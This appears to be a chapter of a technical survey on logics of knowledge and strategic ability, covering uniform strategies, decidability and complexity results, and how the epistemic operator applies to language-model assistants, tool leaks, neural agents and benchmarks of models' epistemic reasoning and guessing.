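Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, showed the problem with a card game. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players get one card each, and player 1 may then keep that card or trade it for the one left over. Suppose player 1 has the ace:

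| Opponent's card | Card left over | If player 1 keeps | If player 1 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | queen | wins | loses |
| queen | king | loses | wins |

With either of the other two cards, player 1 also has a winning choice, but which one it is depends on the opponent's card, which player 1 cannot see. Under ATEL's first semantics, player 1 nevertheless has a winning strategy before the deal: keep the ace against a king and trade it against a queen. Adding a knowledge operator does not help, because K₁⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win₁ is also true.

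Jamroga fixed this by allowing only uniform strategies, which choose the same action after any two histories that the agent cannot tell apart. Game theorists had required this since von Neumann and Morgenstern. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had also mentioned such a condition, but did not include it in the definition of ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩. It would have been hard to add because their models identified an action with the set of its possible outcomes. Trading an ace when the opponent has a king leads to different outcomes from trading it when the opponent has a queen, so the models contained two unrelated actions and no common action "trade". Jamroga therefore gave the actions labels. With uniform strategies, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win₁ is false before the deal, and player 1 can be sure of winning only in a coalition with the dealer.

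Requiring strategies to be uniform makes model checking harder. Without this requirement, an algorithm can find the best action in each state separately, so it runs in time polynomial in the number of states. A uniform strategy must choose the same action in all the states an agent cannot tell apart, and an action that is right in one of them may be wrong in another.

### Three claims about ability

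Jamroga noticed that an oddity remained, because ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win₁ is false before the deal but true after every possible deal. Suppose player 1 has been dealt the ace and the opponent the king. "Always keep" is a uniform strategy that wins from this state, so the formula is true here. It is true after every other deal for similar reasons.

Later authors explained this by separating two kinds of ability, which *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) defines to analyse a voting protocol. An agent has the objective ability to achieve ψ, written ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ᵒψ, if some uniform strategy achieves ψ from the actual state. It has the subjective ability, written ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ˢψ, if some uniform strategy achieves ψ from every state the agent considers possible. The claim that the agent knows it has the objective ability, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩ᵒψ, is stronger than objective ability but weaker than subjective ability.

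We can separate the three with an example adapted from Broersen, Herzig and Troquard's *A Normal Simulation of Coalition Logic and an Epistemic Extension*. Ann is blind and cannot tell whether the light in her room is on. It is off, and she wants it to be on at the next step. She can use the control on the wall or do nothing. In one version, the control is a button that turns the light on if it is off and has no effect if it is on. In another, it is a toggle switch, which turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on. In a third version, which is not in their paper, the control is the button again, and Ann knows that the light is off but not whether the bulb has burnt out. In fact, the bulb works.

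| Situation | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ᵒX on | K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩ᵒX on | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ˢX on |
|---|---|---|---|
| button | true | true | true |
| toggle switch | true | true | false |
| button and a doubtful bulb | true | false | false |

With the toggle switch, Ann considers two states possible. If the light is off, she should flip the switch, and if it is on, she should leave it alone. She knows that one of these actions will work, but neither works in both states. With the doubtful bulb, she considers it possible that nothing she does will turn on the light, so she does not even know that she can succeed.

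If Ann has a subjective ability, she knows that she has the objective ability, because one strategy works from every state she considers possible. By the truth principle, if she knows that she has the objective ability, then she has it. Ann also always knows whether she has a subjective ability. This depends only on which states she considers possible, and in S5 she would consider the same states possible in each of them.

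The kind of ability that matters depends on who chooses the strategy. Objective ability is enough if an engineer who knows that the light is off programs a robot to flip the switch, because the robot will succeed even if it doesn't know that the light is off. A robot that has to work out what to do needs subjective ability.

The distinction also explains the card game. *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) turns questions about subjective ability into questions about objective ability by adding a new starting state, from which an opponent can move to any state that the agent can't distinguish from the original one. A strategy that works from the new state must therefore work from all of those states. The deal has the same role in the card game. Before it, a winning strategy must work for every possible deal, but afterward objective ability requires success only against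 the opponent's actual card.

### Putting knowledge between the choice and the outcome

In ATEL, K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ means that a knows that some strategy works. Philosophers call this knowledge *de dicto*. Knowing of a particular strategy that it works is knowledge *de re*. To express it, K_a would have to come between the choice of a strategy and the claim that the strategy succeeds. ATEL cannot put K_a there because the single operator ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ expresses both.

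Broersen and colleagues split the operator into ◇, which means "for some choice of actions", and [a], where [a]φ means that a's current choice ensures φ. They define indistinguishability between state-action pairs instead of states, so K_a can apply to what a is doing. The formula K_a ◇[a]X on is true for both the button and the toggle switch, while ◇K_a [a]X on is true only for the button. As with p and q, only the order of the operators differs. The logic can also describe what Ann is doing as opposed to what she could do. If she flips the toggle switch while the light is off, [a]X on is true because she is turning on the light, but K_a [a]X on is false because, for all she knows, she is turning it off.

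They object to the logics that use action labels, which require an agent to have the same actions available in any two states it cannot tell apart. Suppose a modeller labels the flip of the toggle switch "turn on" when the light is off and "turn off" when it is on. Ann now has different actions available in the two states, so the model has to let her tell them apart, and she gains knowledge merely because someone renamed her actions. Jamroga's paper assumes that two actions have the same label only if they are the same from the agent's point of view, which suggests a partial reply. On that reading the new labels are a modelling error, because Ann makes the same hand movement in both states and the label has to describe the movement, not its effect. The modeller still has to get this right for every action, as with the choice of observable variables.

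Strategy logic gives each strategy a name, so that formulas can refer to it. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(a, x)φ means that there is a strategy x such that φ is true when a follows x. Adding knowledge operators gives epistemic strategy logic, in which the two kinds of knowledge look like this:

- *de dicto*: K_a ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(a, x) A X on
- *de re*: ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(a, x) K_a A X on

Here A again means "on every continuation". Because strategies have names, the logic can also describe a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would do better by changing only its own strategy. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) drops the requirement that strategies be uniform. Its language can express that a strategy is uniform, so whoever writes a formula decides where to require it.

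### What a coalition has to know

For a coalition, we must also decide whose knowledge counts. Suppose the robot in the corridor succeeds if it drives on when the way is clear and stops when there is an obstacle, while the operator only watches. The states are again 00 (clear, no report), 01 (clear, false alarm) and 11 (obstacle, report). The robot sees only the report, so a uniform strategy must choose the same action in 01 and 11.

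| Who must know that the strategy works | 00 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two together, if they pooled their information | yes | yes | yes |
| each of them | yes | no | no |
| both, as common knowledge | no | no | no |

In state 01, "always drive" works. The operator knows this, but the robot doesn't, because it considers 11 possible. The coalition's members could therefore identify the strategy by talking to each other, but if the robot cannot hear the operator, it doesn't know whether to drive. In state 00, each of them knows that "always drive" works, but this is not common knowledge, because a chain of indistinguishable states leads from 00 to 11, where the strategy would cause a crash.

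The usual definition of subjective ability for coalitions uses the middle row. Even common knowledge would not always be enough. Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow passage can pass if both swerve left or both swerve right. It can be common knowledge that each of these joint strategies works, but the robots collide if one follows the first and the other follows the second. The definition picks strategies for all members at once, as a central planner would, so it assumes that the robots have already agreed on one.

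An agent may also need to know another agent's strategy to interpret that agent's moves. In a card game in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), player b can infer from one of a's moves that her own card has rank 1, but only if she knows a's strategy. But a can safely make the move only if a knows that b will draw this conclusion, so a must also know that b knows a's strategy.

Most logics of knowledge and strategies ignore such inferences. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) points out that agents in these logics do not even take their own strategies into account. For example, a robot that plans to turn left in the dark and does so still considers it possible that it turned right. If the agents keep the same strategies and the same observations throughout, the modeller can correct this by recording the latest actions in the state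 and letting each agent remember its own.

### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

Memory gives an agent new abilities. Suppose a safe has a thousand possible combinations, and an agent sees only whether the door is open. If the agent remembers which combinations it has tried, it can try each one in turn, so it has the subjective ability to open the safe eventually. A memoryless agent sees the same closed door every time and has to dial the same combination again, so it opens the safe only if that combination happens to be correct.

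A finite system has only finitely many memoryless strategies, so an algorithm can try them all. With perfect recall there are infinitely many, because histories can be arbitrarily long, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a coalition has a winning strategy. The inventors of ATL stated this result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and many papers repeated it. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) observed that nobody had published a proof, and gave one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

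Dima and Ţiplea's proof uses Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. They turn each machine into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a coalition that must avoid an error state forever, and agent 3 chooses between branches of the game. Agent 1 sees only one variable and agent 2 sees only another.

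Since agent 3 can choose differently, many histories of the same length are possible. In the proof, each of these represents one cell of the tape or a border between two cells, so that together they represent the whole tape at one moment. Suppose the machine's head moves one cell to the right. The game passes this on as follows:

1. In the history for the old cell, agent 1 has to play the action for this move, or the game enters the error state.
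2. Agent 1 cannot tell this history from the one for the border to its right. Its strategy is uniform, so it plays the same action there.
3. At the next step, agent 2 has to play the action for the move in the border's history.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the border's history from the one for the new cell, so it plays the same action there too, and this puts the head in the new cell.

When the head moves left, the two agents swap roles. The coalition can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. Since no algorithm can decide which machines halt, no algorithm can check ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, where ok means the game is not in the error state.

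The proof uses chains of histories in which agent 1 and agent 2 alternately cannot tell one history from the next. Chains like these also prevent the two generals from gaining common knowledge of an attack. The chains grow without limit as the game goes on, so they can represent a tape of any length. Because the strategies are easy to compute, Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to the agents' imperfect information.

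### Restrictions that make it decidable again

One remedy is to rule out the alternating chains. Agents have hierarchical observation if we can order them so that each sees everything the previous one sees. If agent 2 sees everything agent 1 sees, any histories that agent 2 cannot tell apart also look the same to agent 1, so a chain reaches only histories that agent 1 cannot tell from the starting one. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that model checking is decidable for systems with hierarchical observation. (ATL\* is the version of ATL that combines temporal operators freely, as CTL\* does.) The condition suits an organisation with levels of clearance, but not a robot and an operator who each see something the other cannot.

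*Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2018) applies the same idea to the order of strategies within a formula and uses it to decide whether certain games have a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating from their strategy. The players may have different information, which would break the hierarchy. But once the other players' strategies are fixed, a deviation leads to a single run, so a player with limited information can copy any deviation an all-seeing player could make by performing the same actions at the same times. The algorithm can therefore treat every deviating player as all-seeing, which restores the hierarchy.

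The other remedy is to limit memory. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) model each agent's memory as a small automaton with a fixed number of internal states. This is strictly more powerful than remembering a fixed number of recent steps. Two internal states are enough to remember forever whether an alarm has sounded, whereas an agent that remembers only the last five steps forgets the alarm at the sixth. This does not raise the worst-case complexity in their setting, where transition probabilities are known only approximately.

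### What memoryless strategies cost when variables describe the system

Many tools avoid the problem by considering only memoryless strategies. How hard these are to check depends on the form of the input. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for systems described by true-or-false variables, with a set of observable variables for each agent. Model checkers such as MCMAS and MCK take input that is easy to convert to this form. The table compares the paper's results with those for systems whose states are listed one by one.

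| Logic | States listed | Described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| one-step ability, objective | P | PSPACE |
| one-step ability, subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL, objective or subjective | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL\*, objective or subjective | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| epistemic strategy logic | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

Each problem is as hard as any in its class, except for the entry "between NP and Δ₂ᴾ". P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and Δ₂ᴾ contains those it can solve in polynomial time if it can also call a solver for NP problems. An engineer who can list the states can therefore check ATL with a polynomial number of calls to such a solver, each to determine whether a suitable uniform strategy exists.

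When variables describe the states, even writing down one strategy may take too long. An agent that observes ten true-or-false variables can make 1,024 different observations, and a memoryless strategy is a table that lists an action for each. With two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. A strategy table is such a proof that a coalition *can* do something.

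No single table proves that a coalition *cannot* do something, and ATL formulas may combine claims about what coalitions can and cannot do. For example, a formula might require that the user can reach a state from which the intruder cannot learn the secret. P^NEXP allows for such combinations because it contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with repeated calls to a solver for NEXP problems. Epistemic strategy logic can also alternate between strategies, as in "for every strategy of the intruder, the user has a strategy such that…". AEXP(poly) covers exponential-time computations with a polynomial number of such alternations. He and colleagues show that the problem is this hard even without knowledge operators or "until", so the difficulty comes from the alternating strategies.

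In 2015, Huang, Chen and Su placed ATL with variables in NEXP, but He and colleagues found errors in the proofs of both the lower and upper bounds. The lower bound relied on a formula about the objective ability to achieve something in one step, and checking such formulas needs only polynomial space. For the upper bound, the paper used an exponential-time computation with many alternations, which establishes membership in AEXP(poly) but not in NEXP.

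One-step abilities are the only case in the table where objective and subjective ability differ when the system is described by variables. For objective ability, only the actions in the current state matter, so the algorithm doesn't need to write down a whole strategy. For subjective ability, the strategy has to work in every state that any member considers possible. If Ann confuses many states that Bob can tell apart, Bob's part of the strategy needs an action for each of his observations, even though the strategy lasts only one step.

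P^NEXP means that no polynomial-time algorithm can check every ATL formula on every such system, whether or not P equals NP. This is the worst case, and a particular system may be much easier. The size of a strategy table depends on how many variables the coalition's members observe, not on how many the system has, so it helps to leave out observable variables that make no difference to the formula. The tool MCMAS handles ATL but not ATL\*, perhaps because ATL\* is harder when the states are listed. He and colleagues point out that the two are equally hard when variables describe the system, and they suggest investigating whether MCMAS could support ATL\* efficiently.

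## What these logics can say about what an AI system knows

The agents in the examples so far have had short programs that a modeller could write out. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. It has billions of trained parameters, and nobody can say in detail what it does with its input. But engineers know what the input is, and K depends only on an agent's information and how that information relates to the world.

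### Three meanings of "the system knows"

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, and someone worries that the assistant knows about a secret merger. This could mean three things:

- The assistant's inputs and memory *settle* the matter. There is a merger in every admissible state in which the assistant has the same inputs and memory.
- The assistant *represents* the merger, meaning that something in its internal processing stands for it.
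- The assistant *reports* the merger or acts on it, for example by advising an employee to buy shares.

The formula K_a φ expresses only that the agent's inputs settle φ, not that the agent represents φ or reports it. Each of the three can occur without the others. If an assistant has received an encrypted memo and the public key, its inputs settle what the memo says, but it may be unable to decrypt it. An assistant told to keep a merger secret may represent it and never report it. An assistant that predicts a merger to everyone who asks will sometimes be right, even if its inputs don't settle whether one will happen.

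### A language-model agent with a calendar

A language model's context is the text it receives: its instructions, the user's messages, its own earlier output and the results of any tools it has used. Suppose the assistant has one tool, which searches the company calendar. Four variables are enough for a small model:

| Variable | Meaning | Observable to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| m | the company plans a merger | no |
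| b | the calendar contains a board meeting on a Sunday | no |
| q | the assistant has searched the calendar | yes |
| r | the search result shows a Sunday board meeting | yes |

The assistant observes q and r because they have entered its context, so its output can depend on them. There are two constraints. This board meets on Sundays only to discuss a merger (b → m), and the search result shows a Sunday meeting exactly when the assistant has searched and there is one (r ↔ (q ∧ b)). That leaves six admissible states. Quantifying over the two variables that the assistant does not see gives

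K_a m
= ∀m ∀b (((b → m) ∧ (r ↔ (q ∧ b))) → m)
= r.

If r is true, there is a Sunday meeting and therefore a merger. If r is false, the assistant cannot rule out that m and b are both false. So the assistant knows about the merger exactly when it has seen the Sunday meeting, even though the word "merger" does not appear in the calendar.

Before the search, K_a m is false. But EF K_a m is true if there is a Sunday meeting, because the assistant can search at any time. An agent that chooses its own tool calls should therefore be held to the stronger requirement AG ¬K_a m, which covers every sequence of calls.

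The assistant has perfect recall as long as everything stays in its context. If the software drops the oldest text when the context is full, the assistant has bounded memory instead. If the assistant can save notes to a file and read them later, it can recover what it has lost, so the formal model must include a variable for the file.

Tools differ in how much information their results provide about the world. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish tools that observe the world (such as a database query), tools that compute something from earlier observations, and tools that generate new statements (such as a second language model acting as an expert). They object that common agent software treats all three kinds of result as observations, so a guess by one language model is treated as evidence by another.

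With observable variables, the constraint expresses this distinction. The assistant sees the expert's answer e just as it sees r, so it knows what the expert answered. But no constraint connects e to m, so it learns nothing about the merger. An expert that said "merger" only when there was one would satisfy e → m, so in the logic a better expert could help, although Romanchuk and Bondar say it would not. However, an engineer can establish such a constraint for a database query by reading the code, but not for a language model's answers.

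### The trained weights

The context is only part of the assistant's local state. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models store a vast amount of information about the world in their weights during training, and that users can extract it by asking questions.

Suppose the training data included a memo about the merger. Let w mean that the weights carry a trace of such a memo, with the constraint w → m because nobody would have written it without a merger plan. If w is observable, then K_a m = r ∨ w, so the assistant may know about the merger without opening the calendar. Here "observable" means that the assistant's output can depend on w, not that the assistant can inspect its own weights. The context counts as observable for the same reason.

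A modeller could instead treat the weights as a fixed part of the program, the same in every state. This is harmless for public facts, such as the capital of France, but it does not work for the memo. If the modeller keeps the states without a merger, the assistant counts as ignorant of something it may have memorised. If the modeller deletes those states, the merger becomes common knowledge among all the agents in the model, including customers who have never heard of it.

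Making the weights observable is therefore the better choice, but nobody can fill in the details, because the modeller would have to know which weights the training would have produced in each possible state of the world. When the aim is secrecy, a cautious substitute is to treat every document in the training data as if it were in the context. This probably overstates what the assistant can recall. The modeller also has to be careful about what the documents establish, since an old memo shows only that the company once planned a merger (Once m), and a rumour shows only that somebody wrote it down.

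### What follows from "knows" and "does not know"

The two verdicts differ in strength. Suppose the company plans a merger in state s, the assistant does not know it, and the model of the system is correct. Then in some possible state t, the assistant has the same context and weights but the company plans no merger. Any procedure that works only from the context and weights has the same input in both states, so if it answers "merger" in s, it also answers "merger" in t, where that answer is wrong. Random choices don't help, because the procedure is then equally likely to answer "merger" in both states.

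So no way of processing this information can reliably extract the fact. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, which makes it useful for systems that nobody fully understands.

Saying that the assistant "knows" something gives no comparable guarantee about what it will do. When r is true, the assistant's context settles that there is a merger, but the assistant may never draw that conclusion, just as the eavesdropper who sees a large number may never find its factors. K therefore gives an upper bound on what the assistant can extract. Suppose the context contains 500 invoices and the assistant adds them up with a calculator. In the logic, it gains no knowledge, because the invoices already settled the total, but it may now be able to report the total for the first time.

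Proving AG ¬K_a m is thus strong evidence that the secret is safe, but proving that the assistant will eventually know about a fault shows only that it will have the information it needs. Algorithmic knowledge would narrow this gap by replacing K with the output of an algorithm. Here, though, the algorithm is the network itself, and usually the only way to find its output is to run it.

The stronger verdict is also limited, because "reliably" means without any risk of error. An assistant that does not know about the merger may still make a good guess. If 19 out of 20 companies that suddenly freeze hiring are merging, an assistant that sees a hiring freeze can be right 95% of the time. Ruling out good guesses requires probabilities, as it did for the cryptographers with a biased coin.

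### Mistakes in the model

The guarantee also depends on listing every channel that gives the assistant information. Suppose the company changes the calendar tool to omit board meetings from its results. Without r, the assistant observes only q, and K_a m is false in every state. But suppose the tool also adds the line "1 event hidden" whenever it omits a Sunday meeting. Let h stand for that line, so that h ↔ (q ∧ b). The assistant sees h, and K_a m is now equivalent to h, so a modeller who overlooked the line would wrongly conclude that the secret was safe.

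A missing state causes a different kind of error. Suppose the calendar server sometimes crashes, and the tool then pastes the raw calendar entry into the context. If the modeller assumes that the server never crashes, W leaves out the crash state. The model checker finds that the assistant does not know about the merger in any state of W, and so confirms AG ¬K_a m. This result is correct for every state in W, because adding a state cannot remove the assistant's doubts in the others, but it misses the leak in the crash state.

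An impossible state can also make an agent wrongly seem ignorant. If the modeller forgets the constraint b → m, W includes states where the board meets on a Sunday without a merger. An assistant that has seen the Sunday meeting then seems unsure whether there is a merger, but only because W includes states that cannot occur.

| Mistake | "The assistant does not know m" | "The assistant knows m" |
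|---|---|---|
| a channel is missing from O_a | may be wrong | remains correct |
| a possible state is missing from W | correct in the listed states, but "never knows m" may be wrong | may be wrong |
| W contains an impossible state | may be wrong | remains correct |

The table applies to plain facts such as m. Verdicts about what one agent knows about another's ignorance can be wrong in other ways, because extra information can destroy that kind of knowledge.

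### The University of Surrey's announcement

The University of Surrey's 2023 announcement, *New cyber software can verify how much knowledge AI really knows*, publicised the program-epistemic logic of Rajaona and colleagues. According to the announcement, the software can verify how much information an AI has taken from an organisation's database and whether it has learned too much. The announcement also states that the software could detect an AI that had learned to always win at online poker by exploiting a coding fault. The director of the university's AI institute connected the work to ChatGPT and the privacy of training data.

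The paper proves results about programs without loops, given a list of who can see which variable. Its test cases are the dining cryptographers and Cheryl's birthday, neither of which involves a trained network, a company database or a poker game. The software takes the text of a program as input, so it does not examine a running AI system.

Rajaona says in the announcement that the software can deduce how much AI systems "can learn from their interaction". This is close to what the paper supports, since it concerns what can be deduced from a system's inputs. Whether an AI *has* learned something depends on what it represents, and the paper has no method for finding that out. The paper gives less support to the poker example, because learning to always win involves strategy, and the logic has no operator for strategy. At most, the logic could be used to check whether faulty code reveals an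 opponent's cards.

The method could still be useful for the calendar assistant. An engineer could write the search as the assignment r := q ∧ b, make r visible to the assistant, and use a solver to check whether □_P ¬K_a m holds under the constraint b → m. The solver would return the state where q, b and m are all true. This would test the tool and the company's data, where the leak is, without requiring any analysis of the language model. Since the programs cannot contain loops, the engineer would have to fix the number of tool calls in advance. Rajaona and colleagues also note that their language cannot express some complex private communications that other dynamic logics can.

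### Agents with neural components

Some researchers verify systems that contain neural networks. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends interpreted systems to agents that perceive through a neural network. Each agent's local state has a private part and a percept, which the network computes from the local state and the environment. An ordinary program then determines which actions are available.

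Their test case is a colony that needs guards. An agent loses health by guarding and regains it by resting, and everyone loses health when nobody is on guard. The network determines whether an agent volunteers, can only rest, or has died. In an extended abstract of the same work, they report results for periods of three, four and five time steps. The colony needs at least three agents to have any chance of surviving, and no number of agents guarantees survival. To establish this for colonies of any size, the software had to check only systems of up to three agents and one abstract system that represents larger ones.

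The formulas in this work describe what happens over time and do not contain the knowledge operator K. The same is true of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), which covers agents with memory. Interpreted systems already define K, since two states are indistinguishable to an agent when its private state and percept are the same in both. But to refute K_a φ, a checker would have to find a second reachable state in which the network produces the same percept and φ is false, so it would have to reason about two runs of the network together. No published tool seems to do this for neural agents.

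Such a tool would also bring K closer to what a system represents. Suppose a camera image shows an obstacle but the robot's network outputs "clear". If the local state contains the image, the robot may count as knowing about the obstacle, but if it contains only the network's output, the robot does not. The output can lose distinctions present in the image but cannot add any. An engineer could also check whether the values in one layer of a language model determine the truth of φ. If they do not, and all later processing depends on that layer alone, no later step can reliably recover it. Even if they do, the later layers may not use that information.

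### Language models and epistemic puzzles

A language model may also have to reason about what *others* know, and researchers test this with puzzles like the muddy children. Sileo and Lernould used such puzzles in *MindGames* (2023) and found that the models of the time performed poorly, according to *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026).

Gabay and colleagues tested whether newer models reason from the facts of a puzzle or recognise a familiar type and apply its solution. They used three well-known stories, including the muddy children, and four new ones with the same logic. In one new story, a coach tells ten gymnasts that at least one of them has reached the final, and gives each a list of the others' results. In the first round, the finalists say that they know their own result and the rest say that they don't. A gymnast whose list shows exactly one finalist can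 then conclude that she is not in the final, because that finalist could have known her result so early only if her own list showed no others.

Each puzzle had ten agents, and the language model played one of them. In half of the puzzles, every agent saw all the others but not itself, as in the original. In the other half, each agent saw a random selection of agents, which could include itself unless it was the model's agent. There were 100 puzzles of each kind for each story, 1,400 in all. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in the first round in which it had enough information to determine its own status, so "I don't know" was never correct. A program computed the right answers by deleting states.

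Five of the nine language models tested did no better than chance on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, and Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The table shows the other four models' macro F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases.

| Language model | Known story, ordinary view | New story, ordinary view | Known story, random view | New story, random view |
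|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-235b-a22b-thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

A new story made little difference when the agents had the ordinary view, but random views lowered every score sharply. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on familiar patterns. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the puzzles with random views are also harder to solve. A short formula gives the round in which each agent learns its status under the ordinary view, while random views require tracking the possible states through three rounds. There are 56 states at the start, because the announcement in these puzzles was always that at least eight of the ten agents had the property. GPT-5's results are better evidence, because it scored 0.34 on known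 stories and 0.56 on new ones with exactly the same logic. The story itself must have affected its answers.

Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 0.5, so GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 suggests that it often answered "I don't know" when its prompt settled the question. In such cases, the system knows the answer in the sense of K but doesn't report it.

The models were instructed to answer first and explain afterwards, which may also have put some of them at a disadvantage. A model that does not reason before answering had no chance to work out the puzzle. The four models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. An agent with tools could also write a short program to delete the states, and Gabay and colleagues suggest testing models with tools.

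### Guessing and negative introspection

One might test negative introspection, the principle that an agent always knows when it does not know something, by checking whether language models admit ignorance. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the related model GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%.

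The rate comes from the firm's own benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. For example, a model that answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, got 236 wrong and declined 164 would have a rate of 236/400, or 59%. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so they are not included in the rate.

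If K is about what a system's inputs and memory determine, negative introspection holds trivially, even for a system that guesses every time, so this result has no bearing on it. The result is relevant only if "knows" refers to what the system represents, and even then a wrong answer has several possible explanations.

One explanation is that the model represents its own ignorance and answers anyway. Students do this in exams that don't penalise wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis points out that most tests of language models have given the models and their developers the same incentive to guess. Another is that the model has a false belief, perhaps from an error in its training data, in which case it resembles the woman with the marble and does lack negative introspection. A third is that the weights determine the answer but the model fails to retrieve it. The paper on the benchmark describes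 the rate as the share of wrong guesses when the model "does not know the answer", but the calculation counts all three cases alike.

The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model may be better at detecting when it doesn't know something, or training may have made it more likely to admit it. A more informative test would ask a model in advance which questions it can answer. If the model sorted the questions well but then answered all of them, that would show that it can tell what it doesn't know but guesses anyway.

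### Are language models knowers at all?

Some researchers think all such tests start from a mistake. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models are not epistemic agents and do not form beliefs or models of the world. On their account, a language model generates text by a random walk, sampling each next piece from probabilities learned from other text. It generates true and false sentences in the same way, so a false one is not a malfunction. They compare human and machine judgement in seven respects, including perception, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own errors, and find a fundamental difference in each. They say that access to documents and tools makes a language model more convincing "rather than more knowing".

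Even if they are right, K still applies. The cable between the robot's camera and its program carries information, though it has no beliefs either. Likewise, the assistant that has seen the Sunday meeting can pass on the secret whether or not it understands what a merger is.

Their argument about what language models represent is less convincing, because describing a model's output as a random walk leaves out how the network calculates the probabilities. Suppose the text so far is the record of a chess game. The network might choose the next move from common sequences of moves, or it might keep track of the position on the board. Its output is a random walk through text in both cases, so finding out which method it uses requires evidence from inside the network.

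*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts the warning about mistaking fluent text for knowledge but objects to the comparison behind it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a human who has a body, a society and institutions to a language model in isolation, so much of the difference they find is built into the comparison. A fairer comparison would include the model's surroundings, such as a proof checker that rejects errors in the model's proofs.

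Marchal and colleagues set aside whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They call a system an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals, such as finding things out, without sustained human input, and if its actions shape the information available to others. They relate this to reliabilism, on which a system needs no understanding of truth as long as it tracks the truth reliably. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, leaves open whether AI can be an epistemic agent in its own right, but gives an example that fits reliabilism. The program AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, and a large share of the predictions that researchers have checked against data are very accurate. This record seems to justify believing its next prediction.

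For a reliabilist, then, whether an AI system knows something depends on both the system and the topic. A language model might know a good deal about subjects it answers reliably, but nothing about those on which it guesses.
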